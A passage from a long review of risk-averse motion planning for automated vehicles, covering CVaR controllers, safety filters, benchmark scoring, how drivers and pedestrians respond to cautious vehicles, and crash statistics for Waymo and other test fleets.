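Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that the robust controller is too conservative for this purpose. Their results support this conclusion where the bounds on behaviour are wide, but they don't show that the stochastic controller is safe enough. It passed with as little as 30 to 50 centimetres to spare, and they tried each setting only once. Zero tolerance also means only that no sampled future contained a harmful collision, which doesn't rule one out.

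Their measure of severity has a further problem. It is the difference between the kinetic energies of the two vehicles:

severity = ½ × |m₁v₁² − m₂v₂²|

By this measure of harm, a head-on collision between two cars of equal mass travelling at equal speeds would have a severity of zero, so a risk limit based on it would allow some of the worst crashes.

### Making the predictions pessimistic

A planner can also be made cautious through its predictions. *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022) trains a predictor to exaggerate the probability of outcomes that would be dangerous for the vehicle. A risk-neutral planner then averages over these pessimistic predictions, which approximates the CVaR under the original predictions.

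The main test involved a car and a pedestrian who crossed the road either slowly or quickly, with equal probability. In one example, the car would pass safely behind a quick pedestrian but hit a slow one. The ordinary predictor gave both speeds about the same weight, while the pessimistic one mostly predicted a slow pedestrian.

The researchers then made all pedestrians 25% slower than in training, so the predictor's model of human behaviour was wrong. They scored 500 runs with a cost function that rises as the time to collision falls.

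| Method | Pedestrians | Predictions per decision | Danger cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | As in training | 64 | 0.23 |
| Risk-neutral | 25% slower | 64 | 0.44 |
| CVaR in the planner | 25% slower | 64 | 0.37 |
| Pessimistic predictor | 25% slower | 64 | 0.34 |
| CVaR in the planner | 25% slower | 1 | 0.46 |
| Pessimistic predictor | 25% slower | 1 | 0.34 |

The wrong model nearly doubled the danger for the risk-neutral planner. Pessimistic predictions removed about half of the increase, and CVaR in the planner removed a third. This fits the interpretation of CVaR as doubt about the probabilities, which few of the other experiments test so directly. With only one prediction, CVaR in the planner gave no protection, because a single outcome has no worst 5% to average. The pessimistic predictor did not need this average during planning, because training had already biased it towards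 bad outcomes.

The comparison measures only danger, so it doesn't show how much the pessimism slowed the car. The delay could be substantial, because a pessimistic predictor is deliberately inaccurate. On recorded traffic from Waymo, the best of 16 ordinary predictions missed the other road user's final position by 3.8 metres on average. The error rose to 10.1 metres at a setting equivalent to the worst 5% of outcomes. Nishimura and colleagues also warn that their method is too pessimistic because it predicts each road user separately and ignores how people avoid danger. They add that it may still underestimate extremely rare but catastrophic risks.

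### When a safety filter freezes the vehicle

Recent planners often combine a learned driver with a safety filter, which checks each steering or acceleration command and changes it if it is too dangerous. A common type uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter requires that

rate of change of h + κh ≥ 0

The vehicle may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but must slow its approach as it gets closer. The constant κ sets how late it can start slowing.

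Li and colleagues, who measure uncertainty by the disagreement among an ensemble of networks, tested such filters at a junction without traffic lights. In the harder of their two tests, the vehicle turned left through traffic 50% denser than in the standard test. They counted a run as frozen if the vehicle ran out of time because it made too little progress, and they counted both collisions and breaches of traffic rules as violations.

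| Planner | Completed | Frozen | Violations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner without a filter | 61.3% | 3.3% | 35.3% | 8.7 m/s |
| Best rival safety method | 81.6% | 1.9% | 16.5% | 8.4 m/s |
| CVaR without a filter | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% | 7.5 m/s |
| CVaR with a fixed filter | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% | 3.2 m/s |
| CVaR with an adaptive filter | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.7 m/s |

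The fixed filter had the fewest violations, mainly because the vehicle hardly moved. It lost this advantage in the easier test, where the vehicle had varied destinations. The violation rate was 4.6% with the fixed filter and 4.5% with the adaptive one, but the vehicle froze in 86% of runs with the fixed filter and 3% with the adaptive one. With a second filter formula, the fixed version froze the vehicle in 82% of runs and still had more violations than the adaptive version (8.7% against 5.8%). In this test the fixed filter was over-cautious in the strict sense, since the vehicle gave up nearly all its progress and was no safer.

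The adaptive filter avoids this by loosening the safety condition whenever the networks' uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, which is most of the time. Above that level it tightens the condition, and above the 97.5th percentile it tightens it twice as fast. Training probably also explains part of the contrast. Li and colleagues point out that a vehicle that hardly moves collects little varied experience, so an overly strict filter prevents the learner from improving.

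Compared with no filter, the adaptive filter halved violations in the dense test but lowered the average speed by about 11% and froze the vehicle more often. The CVaR setting, α, involved a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues varied it from 1 to 0.1 and chose 0.25. They found that smaller values generally reduced violations, until the planner began to treat normal traffic as dangerous and froze.

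The risk-averse planner's violation rate rose from 4.5% in the easier test to 7.9% in the harder one, a factor of about 1.8. The ordinary learner's rose from 21.1% to 35.3%, a factor of about 1.7. The risk-averse planner was much safer in both tests, but the harder conditions increased violations by roughly the same proportion for both. Whether the framework is remarkably robust in dense traffic, as the paper describes it, therefore depends on whether robustness means a lower violation rate than the ordinary learner's or a smaller proportional increase.

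### Being cautious only when the margin shrinks

If the risk is concentrated in a few moments, a vehicle could use a cautious controller only then. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, designed a monitor to determine when to switch. It counts how many of the last five control steps met the safety condition by less than a chosen margin. When the count reaches a limit, which they set at one, a CVaR controller takes over. This controller draws ten possible positions for the vehicle and ten for each pedestrian, and bases its decision on the worst 5% of the resulting combinations.

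The researchers tried two versions, one that switches as soon as the count reaches the limit and one that also waits until the ordinary controller fails to find an acceptable command. In the hardest test, three pedestrians crossed the vehicle's path, and the vehicle's measurements of their positions could be wrong by up to 5 metres in each direction. The researchers ran each controller 300 times and counted a run as a success if the vehicle stayed more than 2.8 metres from every pedestrian.

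| Controller | Success | Average closest distance | Average distance from intended path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores measurement errors | 67% | 6.3 m | 3.9 m |
| CVaR at every step | 98% | 11.3 m | 4.2 m |
| Switches when the margin shrinks | 96% | 8.3 m | 3.6 m |
| Switches when no command is acceptable | 94% | 7.1 m | 3.2 m |

Both switching controllers were much safer than the one that ignored errors, and they also stayed closer to the intended path. In further runs, they used CVaR in only about 1% to 3% of steps. The vehicle could therefore avoid a pedestrian and return to its path quickly, whereas it took longer detours under constant caution.

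The improvements in both safety and time are partly due to a weak baseline, because the ordinary controller treated measurements as exact when they could be several metres out. The switching controllers were somewhat less safe than constant CVaR. A success rate of 94% means about 18 failures in 300 runs, compared with about 6 at 98%.

Distance from the path is also an incomplete measure of progress, because a car that stopped in its lane for a minute would not deviate from its path. Chang and colleagues average this distance only over successful runs, which leaves out a third of the runs by the controller that ignored errors.

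### Choosing among whole trajectories

In the newest systems, one large network often turns camera images into a set of possible trajectories, and another part picks one. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, kept an existing planner of this kind, called DrivoR, and replaced only the part that picks. Their evaluator considers each of 64 trajectories under four possible futures and estimates ten points on the distribution of outcomes. It then calculates

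score = ½ × average + ½ × CVaR − 0.1 × standard deviation

where CVaR is the average of the two lowest points (α = 0.2) and the standard deviation measures how much the outcome varies between the four futures.

The new evaluator was tested on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses short scenes from recorded traffic. The planner chooses a trajectory, and the benchmark simulates the next few seconds as if everyone else moved as they did in the recording. The new evaluator raised the score for avoiding at-fault collisions from 98.9 to 99.5, cutting these collisions by roughly half. The progress score fell from 89.1 to 88.7. On a harder version of the benchmark, safety again rose and progress fell slightly, from 70.0 to 68.7 in the second of its two stages.

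The pattern was different on HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes in three dimensions and lets the planner keep driving. The overall driving score, which includes collisions, rose from 35.7 to 39.5, and the average share of the route completed rose slightly, from 49.8% to 50.1%. One likely reason is that mistakes add up over a longer drive, so a safer choice early can help the vehicle get further.

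That small gain in distance did not hold across all four groups of scenarios. Route completion fell from 80.9% to 76.5% in easy scenarios and from 47.1% to 46.3% in extreme ones, but rose in the two groups between them. The unweighted average of the four groups fell from 53.1% to 52.6%, so the reported gain presumably depends on how many scenarios each group contains. One would expect the loss in easy scenarios if the planner is cautious when it doesn't need to be.

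Zhao and colleagues also added the parts of their evaluator one at a time, which helps to show how much of the benefit came from risk aversion. The complete evaluator scored 2.3 points higher than a simplified version on the standard NAVSIM test and 5.7 points higher on the hard one. Risk-sensitive ranking, the last part added, contributed 0.3 and 0.7 of those points. Most of the improvement came from better predictions of each trajectory's consequences.

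In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also aim to improve prediction. Their software learns a model of how traffic will respond to its actions. Recordings of good driving contain few crashes, so a model trained on them is poor at predicting what follows a mistake, and a planner that looks for the highest predicted return tends to pick actions whose return the model overestimates. The researchers therefore had partly trained drivers make mistakes in simulation, while an expert program recorded what it would have done in each situation. The planner scores each manoeuvre by its predicted return minus a capped penalty for the predicted probability of a collision. This is closer to a risk-neutral planner with an added crash penalty than to CVaR.

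In the driving simulator CARLA, SAFER completed 95% of its routes on average, more than any of the methods Qu and colleagues compared it with. It also had the highest total reward in another simulator, MetaDrive, with 53.4 in ordinary traffic and 49.0 in traffic designed to cause crashes. These results suggest that a planner can gain both safety and progress by learning the consequences of mistakes. However, total reward combines the two, so it doesn't show how much of each a planner gained.

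Qu and colleagues train SAFER's collision predictor so that braking harder does not raise the predicted risk. This is sensible when the danger is ahead. The choice matters for hesitant driving because it discourages the planner from learning that a car can be hit from behind when it brakes suddenly.

Across these studies, safety and progress tended to improve together when the original planner made avoidable mistakes, such as trusting bad measurements or freezing under a fixed filter. Once those mistakes were gone, extra caution usually meant giving up some speed or distance. Sunberg and Kochenderfer compare planners using a curve that shows this trade-off. A planner that falls short of the curve can improve both safety and progress, but one already on it has to give up some of one to gain more of the other.

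### Whose risk the planner counts

A planner that avoids risk to its own vehicle may shift that risk to other road users. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) compared three planners. The egoistic planner counted only the risk to the automated vehicle, the altruistic planner counted only the risk to other road users, and the collective planner weighted both equally.

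Risk here means the expected severity of a collision. The two parties can face different risks because a crash may hurt one more than the other, or because one has a poorer view of what is about to happen. For example, a cyclist may see a car clearly while the car's driver can't see the cyclist. The planner therefore also estimates how well others can predict its movements.

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one lowered the risk to each other road user by 8% to 22%, depending on how well others could predict the vehicle, but raised the risk to the vehicle by 7% to 9%. The altruistic planner produced the highest total risk because it put its own vehicle in so much danger.

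In one example, the egoistic planner turned left before another car reached the junction, while the other two planners let that car pass. But counting other people's risk didn't always make the vehicle more cautious. In a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap further back when they couldn't. Saving time is therefore not the only reason to drive decisively, since a vehicle whose intentions are clear is less dangerous to other people.

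The size of the effect is uncertain because the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain those road users were about what the vehicle would do. The researchers say that models of how other people predict an automated vehicle are still at an early stage. A real planner would have to estimate this uncertainty, and if it overestimated how predictable the vehicle was to other drivers, it would take gaps that alarmed them.

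How risk-averse a planner is and whose risk it counts are also separate choices. An egoistic planner can apply a very strict CVaR criterion and still force another driver to brake, as long as its own passengers are safe.

### What a benchmark score rewards

Benchmarks combine safety and progress into one score, so they set a price for collisions in the same way as a planner's rewards do. NAVSIM's standard score for a scene is

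no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term is at most 1, and the benchmark multiplies the average score over all scenes by 100. These weights reproduce the score of 94.8 that Zhao and colleagues list for human drivers, who had no at-fault collisions in the recordings and scored 87.5 for progress.

An at-fault collision with another road user reduces the score for that scene to zero, so the loss can't exceed one scene's score. A typical good scene scores about 0.95, of which full progress contributes 5/12 of a point. A collision therefore loses as many points as full progress earns in about 2.3 scenes. Each scene lasts four seconds, so a planner could have one extra collision and keep the same score if it gained about nine seconds' worth of progress elsewhere. This penalty is even smaller than the 44 seconds in Bernhard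 and colleagues' rewards.

Researchers choose between designs by comparing benchmark scores, so the weights can influence which planners they develop further. The benchmark is not meant as a rule for driving on public roads, however, and its time-to-collision term also penalises near misses. DrivoR and RiSE-Drive both made more progress than the human drivers, who had no collisions. By the same calculation, RiSE-Drive lost only about three seconds of progress for each collision it avoided, so its extra caution raised its score.

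The balance between safety and progress differs between the two NAVSIM tests. On the standard test, planners with higher scores generally made more progress. On the hard test, the three planners with the highest scores had first-stage progress between 67 and 73. An older planner called LTF reached 84, but its total score was less than half of theirs, and it left the road and caused collisions more often. The hard test also uses an extended score, with added terms for driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and comfort. The two tests may therefore favour different driving partly because of how they are scored, and not only because the traffic is harder.

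### Why the figures don't carry over to roads

The collision rates in these experiments are far higher than any operator could accept. Bernhard and colleagues' best average, 0.70%, is one collision in about 143 turns. A car that made ten such turns a day would crash about every two weeks. The CVaR planner had no collisions in one task, but even that result proves little about real safety. After 10,000 runs without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, or about one crash a year for the same car. Simulations of this size can be used to rank planners that crash often, but they are too small to distinguish a safe planner from one that is ten times safer.

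Testing a network many times also doesn't show how much its performance depended on luck in training. Bernhard and colleagues tested the best version of each network that training had produced, so their 10,000 runs measure precisely how one network drives, but another with the same design might behave differently. Li and colleagues repeated the training three times, and the results varied widely for some methods. A planner that learned the distribution of returns but had no safety filter completed 80.8% of the easier runs on average, with a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for the full framework. Steadier training may be one of the full framework's advantages, but three attempts are too few to say how large the difference in safety is.

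Most of the experiments also use test traffic that resembles the training traffic. Nishimura and colleagues' exception is a reason for caution, because they changed only the pedestrians' walking speed, and moving to a new city could easily change the traffic more.

The simulated drivers in Bernhard and colleagues' experiment, in NAVSIM and in the 2026 study by Tolksdorf and colleagues never lose patience with a hesitant vehicle, never learn that it always gives way, and never overtake it dangerously. Tests with such drivers can measure the seconds that a cautious vehicle loses, but will miss much of the trouble it causes for the people around it.

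## Studies of people who drive near or ride in automated vehicles

Researchers have to watch people in a simulator or on the road to learn how they respond to a cautious or assertive vehicle. Participants in a simulator may not behave as they would in traffic, because they cannot get hurt. Drivers on the road face real danger, but researchers can rarely choose who meets the automated vehicle or ask drivers why they pulled out.

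### Attitudes to risk among human drivers

Majumdar and Pavone suggested that designers could learn a risk criterion from the way people judge risk. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), they joined Singh, Lacotte and other colleagues to try this with ten people in a driving simulator, extending an earlier experiment with a simpler game. Each participant used a steering wheel and pedals to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front had a 30% chance each of braking, accelerating or carrying on as before, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities.

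The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's preferences from their actions. The standard version assumes that people choose the actions with the best average outcome according to those preferences, so it treats them as risk-neutral. The researchers' version also estimates a range of probabilities for each manoeuvre and assumes that the person prepares for the worst combination within those ranges. They fitted both versions to about a minute of each person's driving, then used them to predict the next minute.

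The risk-sensitive version predicted the distance between the cars with 2.6% to 22% less error for each of the ten participants. One very cautious participant stayed about six car lengths back on average and drove as if the chance of braking were between 50% and 85%. A CVaR planner would need an α of about 0.35 to weight braking at 85%. Another participant stayed about three car lengths back and was close to risk-neutral in this task, since the two versions predicted that person's driving about equally well.

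Drivers' attitudes to risk matter to a planner that has to predict what they will do. At one point when the cars were close together, the cautious participant braked. The risk-sensitive version had given braking a probability of about 89%, while the risk-neutral version's predictions were widely scattered and included the participant moving even closer.

The experiment can't fully separate caution from a mistaken belief. Someone who thought the car in front braked most of the time would look the same as someone who knew the true figure and disliked the risk. A third participant seemed to expect very little braking but was unsure how often the car in front would accelerate, and still slowed down early, which is hard to describe as extra weight on bad outcomes. The participants were also told to stay close and could crash without harm, so their distances are weak evidence of how they drive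 on a real road. None of them had to decide whether to cross in front of another car.

People may not weight severity by probability, as a risk-neutral decision requires. Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, collected 277 online clips in which a car under automated control did something abnormal, such as braking abruptly or drifting across a lane line. They showed clips to more than 400 people, who judged risk more by how severe an outcome would be than by how likely it was. That resembles risk aversion, but about two-thirds of the participants failed to recognise the danger before the incident happened. Participants also watched on a screen rather than from inside the car, and saw only incidents that someone had chosen to upload.

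### Cutting in front of automated vehicles

If drivers exploit cautious vehicles, they should accept smaller gaps when cutting in front of them. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 scenes recorded by Waymo cars for cut-ins. They found 706 in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of a human-driven vehicle nearby. The median gap was 7.6 metres for the Waymo car and 9.6 metres for human-driven vehicles.

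The difference remained among vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, with median gaps of 7.5 and 9.3 metres. At those speeds, a car covers the extra 1.8 metres in less than a fifth of a second. The two groups also overlap heavily. If one case were picked at random from each group, the gap in front of the Waymo car would be shorter about 57% of the time.

Gaps below 5 metres were less common in front of the Waymo car (9% of cases) than in front of human-driven vehicles (14%). Drivers deliberately exploiting the car's caution would presumably have produced more of these short gaps.

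It is also unclear how dangerous the shorter gaps were. Alhuraish and colleagues report that the car cutting in was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car, which would have widened the gap. But they also write that the Waymo car was at least as fast as the other car in 91% of cases. They give a median of 7.6 metres for the gap on entering the lane and 12.1 metres for the smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre. The second median can't be larger than the first, so at least one of them must measure something other than what the paper describes.

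Even if the difference in gaps is real, it could have several causes. Drivers may expect the Waymo car to give way, or they may have learned that it brakes reliably and judge the risk accurately. The researchers add that the Waymo car tends to leave more room, which could affect which gaps drivers use. They also note that the human-driven vehicles were up to 75 metres away, perhaps in different traffic.

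### Who goes first at an all-way stop

At junctions where every approach has a stop sign, drivers have to decide among themselves who goes first, which is closer to the problem of going or waiting. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (*Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, 2024) studied such junctions in recordings from Waymo cars in six cities and from cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft tested in Palo Alto, California. They measured the time between one vehicle clearing the point where two paths cross and the next vehicle reaching it.

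| Who crossed second | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
|---|---|---|
| A human driver, after another human driver | 4.1 s | 4.7 s |
| A human driver, after the automated vehicle | 3.8 s | 3.9 s |
| The automated vehicle, after a human driver | 5.3 s | 7.4 s |

Lyft's and Waymo's vehicles both left more time than human drivers did, and Lyft's left the most. Human drivers followed a Lyft car about 0.8 seconds sooner than they followed another human driver. For Waymo cars, the difference was about a quarter of a second and could be due to chance.

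Rahmani and colleagues also estimated, moment by moment, which vehicle would arrive first if both kept their current speed. Drivers who went first had more often been due to arrive second when the other vehicle was a Lyft car than when it was a Waymo car. The researchers conclude that people took advantage of Lyft cars more often, probably because these cars drove more conservatively.

The pattern fits that explanation, but it would also appear if the Lyft car slowed early and the human driver kept going. The researchers based the comparison on how the distributions looked. They also tested whether encounters in which the human went first differed from those in which the automated vehicle did, and found a significant difference only for Lyft. At crossings, the largest gap between these two distributions was 18 percentage points for Lyft and 13 for Waymo, so the difference in significance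 may mostly reflect a larger Lyft sample.

### Automation or the expectation of yielding

Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov (2024), in *In the driver's mind*, asked 30 people in a simulator to decide whether to overtake a slow car while another car approached in the opposite lane. In one of two sessions, an experimenter sat at a second steering wheel and pretended to drive the approaching car. The same software controlled that car in both sessions to remove differences in how it drove.

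Over 3,438 decisions, participants were about as likely to overtake in front of the automated car as in front of the supposedly human-driven one. Their odds of overtaking in front of the human-driven car could have been from about 10% lower to 40% higher than in front of the automated car, so the experiment rules out a large average difference but not a moderate one. Individuals also varied substantially.

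The approaching car sometimes braked for two seconds and then returned to its original speed. Even braking at 5 m/s² had no detectable effect on whether participants overtook. The car first appeared at least 240 metres away, where a change of speed is hard to see. In an earlier study, similar slowing had influenced drivers at a junction. Still, designers can't assume that people will notice a brief movement intended as a signal.

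Mohammad and colleagues also suggest why earlier results conflict. In two studies, researchers told participants how automated vehicles would behave, and participants accepted smaller gaps near them. Studies that gave no such information found no difference. Rahmani and colleagues describe a similar result from the road, where only drivers who believed in the technology followed automated vehicles more closely. People therefore seem to respond to what they expect a vehicle to do, and automation by itself may matter little. If so, an experiment with inexperienced participants could miss a change in behaviour that develops as a city's drivers get to know a fleet.

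In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (2022), Şahin, Hemesath and Boll had 36 people deliver pizzas in virtual reality. Participants could earn a little money by crossing through a gap in traffic instead of waiting for a safe and legal opportunity. They did so more often when the next car was automated. In a second part, they could signal a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. The comparison indicated that people crossed in front of automated cars largely because a crash was less likely, rather than because the cars were automated. Traffic rules and their enforcement made participants less likely to cross illegally in front of either kind of car.

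Other pedestrians have shown the opposite tendency. Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study of 180 people in which automated vehicles were among the factors linked to longer waits before crossing. *Stopping Aside* uses video recordings from real streets to show pedestrians stepping aside and stopping to let a self-driving shuttle pass. Such recordings show that some people are considerate towards automated vehicles, but they can't show how common that is.

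*Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a comparison in which people were more cautious about crossing in virtual reality than on the street, even though virtual vehicles can't hurt them. Angulo and colleagues (2023) observed 153 pedestrians at a crosswalk in Virginia and tested 49 people in virtual reality. The critical gap, roughly the shortest gap a typical person will accept, was 5.1 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in virtual reality. A virtual-reality experiment could therefore underestimate how often people step out in front of a real vehicle, even if it correctly shows which vehicle they prefer to cross in front of.

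### When people misread hesitation

A hesitant vehicle can also cause trouble for people who don't want to exploit it. Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen examined this in *The Halting Problem* (2023), a study of self-driving cars in traffic. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos by enthusiasts trying out the cars, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

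In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street. As the car slows down, the parents wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family then starts to cross just as the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. The family reasonably took the stop to mean that the car was waiting for them, so stopping didn't make this encounter safe.

Brown's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) reports that the cars in these recordings most often responded to an unusual situation by stopping. Some of the situations were trivial, such as a slightly misplaced traffic cone or another driver who was slow to enter a four-way stop. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes the same problem in Brown's later filming in the United States. After stopping at a four-way junction, an automated car can wait so long that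 it moves off at the same time as someone else, and then stops again. Other drivers can't tell whether it is going or waiting.

Waiting does not necessarily keep a planner's options open, because other people start responding to each pause and small movement before the planner has chosen what to do. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) similarly argues that vehicles in cities need to interact with people rather than rely only on stopping.

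Researchers can replay the videos second by second, which makes them good evidence of how a misunderstanding develops. But they are poor evidence of how often misunderstandings happen, because people choose which drives to upload and the researchers looked for moments when something went wrong. Human drivers also confuse each other at four-way stops, and these videos don't show whether that is less common than confusion involving automated cars.

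The measurements at all-way stops fit Brown's account but do not confirm it. In the Lyft recordings, the peak braking a human driver needed to avoid a conflict averaged 0.88 m/s² when crossing after the automated vehicle and 0.61 m/s² when crossing after another human driver, both of which are gentle. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people were unsure whether the vehicle was yielding and so slowed down late. But drivers who knew exactly what the vehicle was doing and chose to follow it closely would produce the same figures.

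*Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?* (Lee, Sidorov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether pedestrians can tell why a car is slowing down. In virtual reality, 29 people stood beside a narrow road with a red traffic light further along. In four-fifths of the trials, the approaching car stopped to let them cross. In the rest, it slowed down only to join the queue at the light.

Participants crossed every time the car stopped for them, and in 54% to 57% of the trials in which it was slowing for a traffic light. Most of those who crossed in the traffic-light trials set off as soon as the gap opened, while the car was still more than 39 metres away, so they were probably judging the gap rather than the braking. When the car was between 6 and 39 metres away, people started to cross in 11% of the traffic-light trials and 21% of the trials in which it was stopping for them. This suggests they could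 tell to some extent, but not reliably, whether the car was braking for them or for the light.

Flashing the headlights raised these figures to 17% and 34%, so the signal encouraged people to cross whether or not the car was giving way. A designer who adds such a signal to clarify what a hesitant vehicle will do needs to make sure it appears only when the vehicle will yield. The experiment may exaggerate the danger, since the car had stopped in most earlier trials and participants had learned to expect it to stop.

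### What passengers and pedestrians prefer

Basu and colleagues found in 2017 that people tended to prefer an automated car that drove more defensively than they did, so copying a customer's own driving would be a poor way to choose a vehicle's style. But the finding doesn't show how much delay people would accept for a more defensive drive, and it dates from before most people could take a driverless taxi. A regular customer who is late for work may see a long wait at a junction differently from a study participant.

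Passengers' preferences are also weak evidence about safety. After a few rides, passengers know how often the car braked hard or sat waiting, but they have learned almost nothing about its collision rate. Their ratings mostly reflect comfort and how safe they felt. A planner could improve those ratings by braking more smoothly without crossing any more cautiously.

Unlike passengers, pedestrians gain nothing from a faster trip, so they have different reasons to care about driving style. *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 30 people encountered cars that drove defensively, normally or aggressively, at crossings with and without traffic lights. Şahin and colleagues summarise the result as people trusting the cars more when they drove defensively and when the crossing had lights. The effect of driving style depended on whether there was a light,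 which is plausible because pedestrians can already use a light to judge when to cross.

Trust also correlated strongly with participants' behaviour, including how long they spent jaywalking and how far they were from a collision. A driving style that pedestrians like may therefore change what they do in front of the vehicle, and the planner would have to allow for that.

Defensive driving can include moving off promptly, since a pedestrian who has stepped aside for a shuttle bus gains nothing if it stays where it is. Hannah Pelikan, who filmed self-driving shuttle buses while riding in them, told Stockholm University that a sudden stop can frustrate people in a hurry, even when it is technically the safest choice. She argues that when people make room for a vehicle, it should be able to accelerate quickly.

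## Crash records of driverless fleets

Drivers who can't tell whether an automated vehicle is about to stop or go may run into the back of it. If caution causes crashes, this is the most likely way. Researchers can test this idea against crash records, although the companies differ in their cars, cities and reporting requirements.

### Test vehicles in California, 2014–2020

In *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, Goodall (2021) used the crash reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers. The human figure came from a study that recorded more than 3,500 volunteers in their own cars. Both figures include very light bumps, which are mostly absent from police records.

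Part of the gap came from where the cars drove. In business and industrial districts, the volunteers' rate was 7.6 per million miles, and in dense urban areas it was 6.6. Waymo tested mostly in suburban Mountain View, where its rate was 10.4, close enough to 7.6 for chance to explain the difference. Cruise, owned by General Motors, tested mostly in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. Goodall could not rule out that the city's traffic explained Cruise's higher rate.

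Goodall also separated crashes in which the car in front had stopped from those in which it was moving.

| Rear-struck crashes per million miles | Stopped | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test vehicles | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial districts | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Human drivers, dense urban areas | 0 | 6.9 |

The test cars had 55 crashes while moving and 58 while stopped. The difference from human drivers was much clearer when the test cars were stopped, so Goodall suspects that when and where they stopped mattered more than how they braked. Automated vehicles came to a complete stop at stop signs and before turning right at a red light, where a driver behind might expect the car in front to keep rolling. Many were turning right when the other car hit them, but Goodall had no figures for human drivers making the same turn.

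Waymo's cars were stopped in 37 of the 47 crashes in which they were hit from behind, while Cruise's were stopped in 20 of 67. Based on the mileage implied by Goodall's rates, Waymo's cars were hit from behind about 8.2 times per million miles while stopped and 2.2 times while moving. The rate while moving is well below the human rate in business districts, so the explanation about stops fits Waymo. Cruise's cars were hit about 31 times per million miles while moving, which could reflect sudden braking or San Francisco's traffic.

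*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) gives similar details for 14 rear-end crashes. In eight of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo car that was travelling straight and had stopped for a traffic control or was slowing gradually. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines 322 Californian crashes up to January 2024. Damage was most common at the rear of the automated vehicle, and about three-quarters of the crashes caused only slight damage.

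These crashes are weak evidence against risk-averse planning in particular. The law requires a full stop at a stop sign, so a risk-neutral planner that obeyed it would have stopped in the same place. A route with many junctions also gives following drivers more chances per mile to hit a stationary car.

### Driverless Waymo cars, 2021–2024

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published a more recent comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million miles that Waymo cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They compared these with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

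Companies have to report much lighter crashes than drivers normally report to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each automated-vehicle crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they counted 159 as reportable, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo rate ÷ human rate (95% interval) |
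|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Rear-struck | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |

The two rear-end rows cover crashes between two vehicles. Waymo cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is based on only 13 crashes, and its interval includes a ratio of 1 (no difference). The study therefore doesn't establish that other drivers hit Waymo cars from behind less often, but it makes a large excess of such crashes unlikely at this level of severity.

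If excessive caution had caused all 13 rear-struck crashes, it would have added 0.26 crashes per million miles, while Waymo's rate of hitting others was lower by 0.39. A driving style responsible for both effects would still have prevented more rear-end crashes than it caused. Caution probably accounts for only part of either effect, since the software is also never distracted by a phone.

### Light bumps and reportable crashes

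The different severity thresholds help to explain why Goodall's results look so much worse. About 80% of the front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined were too minor to meet their threshold. Only 14% of crashes met the threshold when the automated vehicle had stopped, compared with 43% when it was travelling at 11 to 24 mph. Goodall found the clearest excess in crashes with a stationary car, so automated vehicles could have more light bumps than human drivers without having more reportable crashes.

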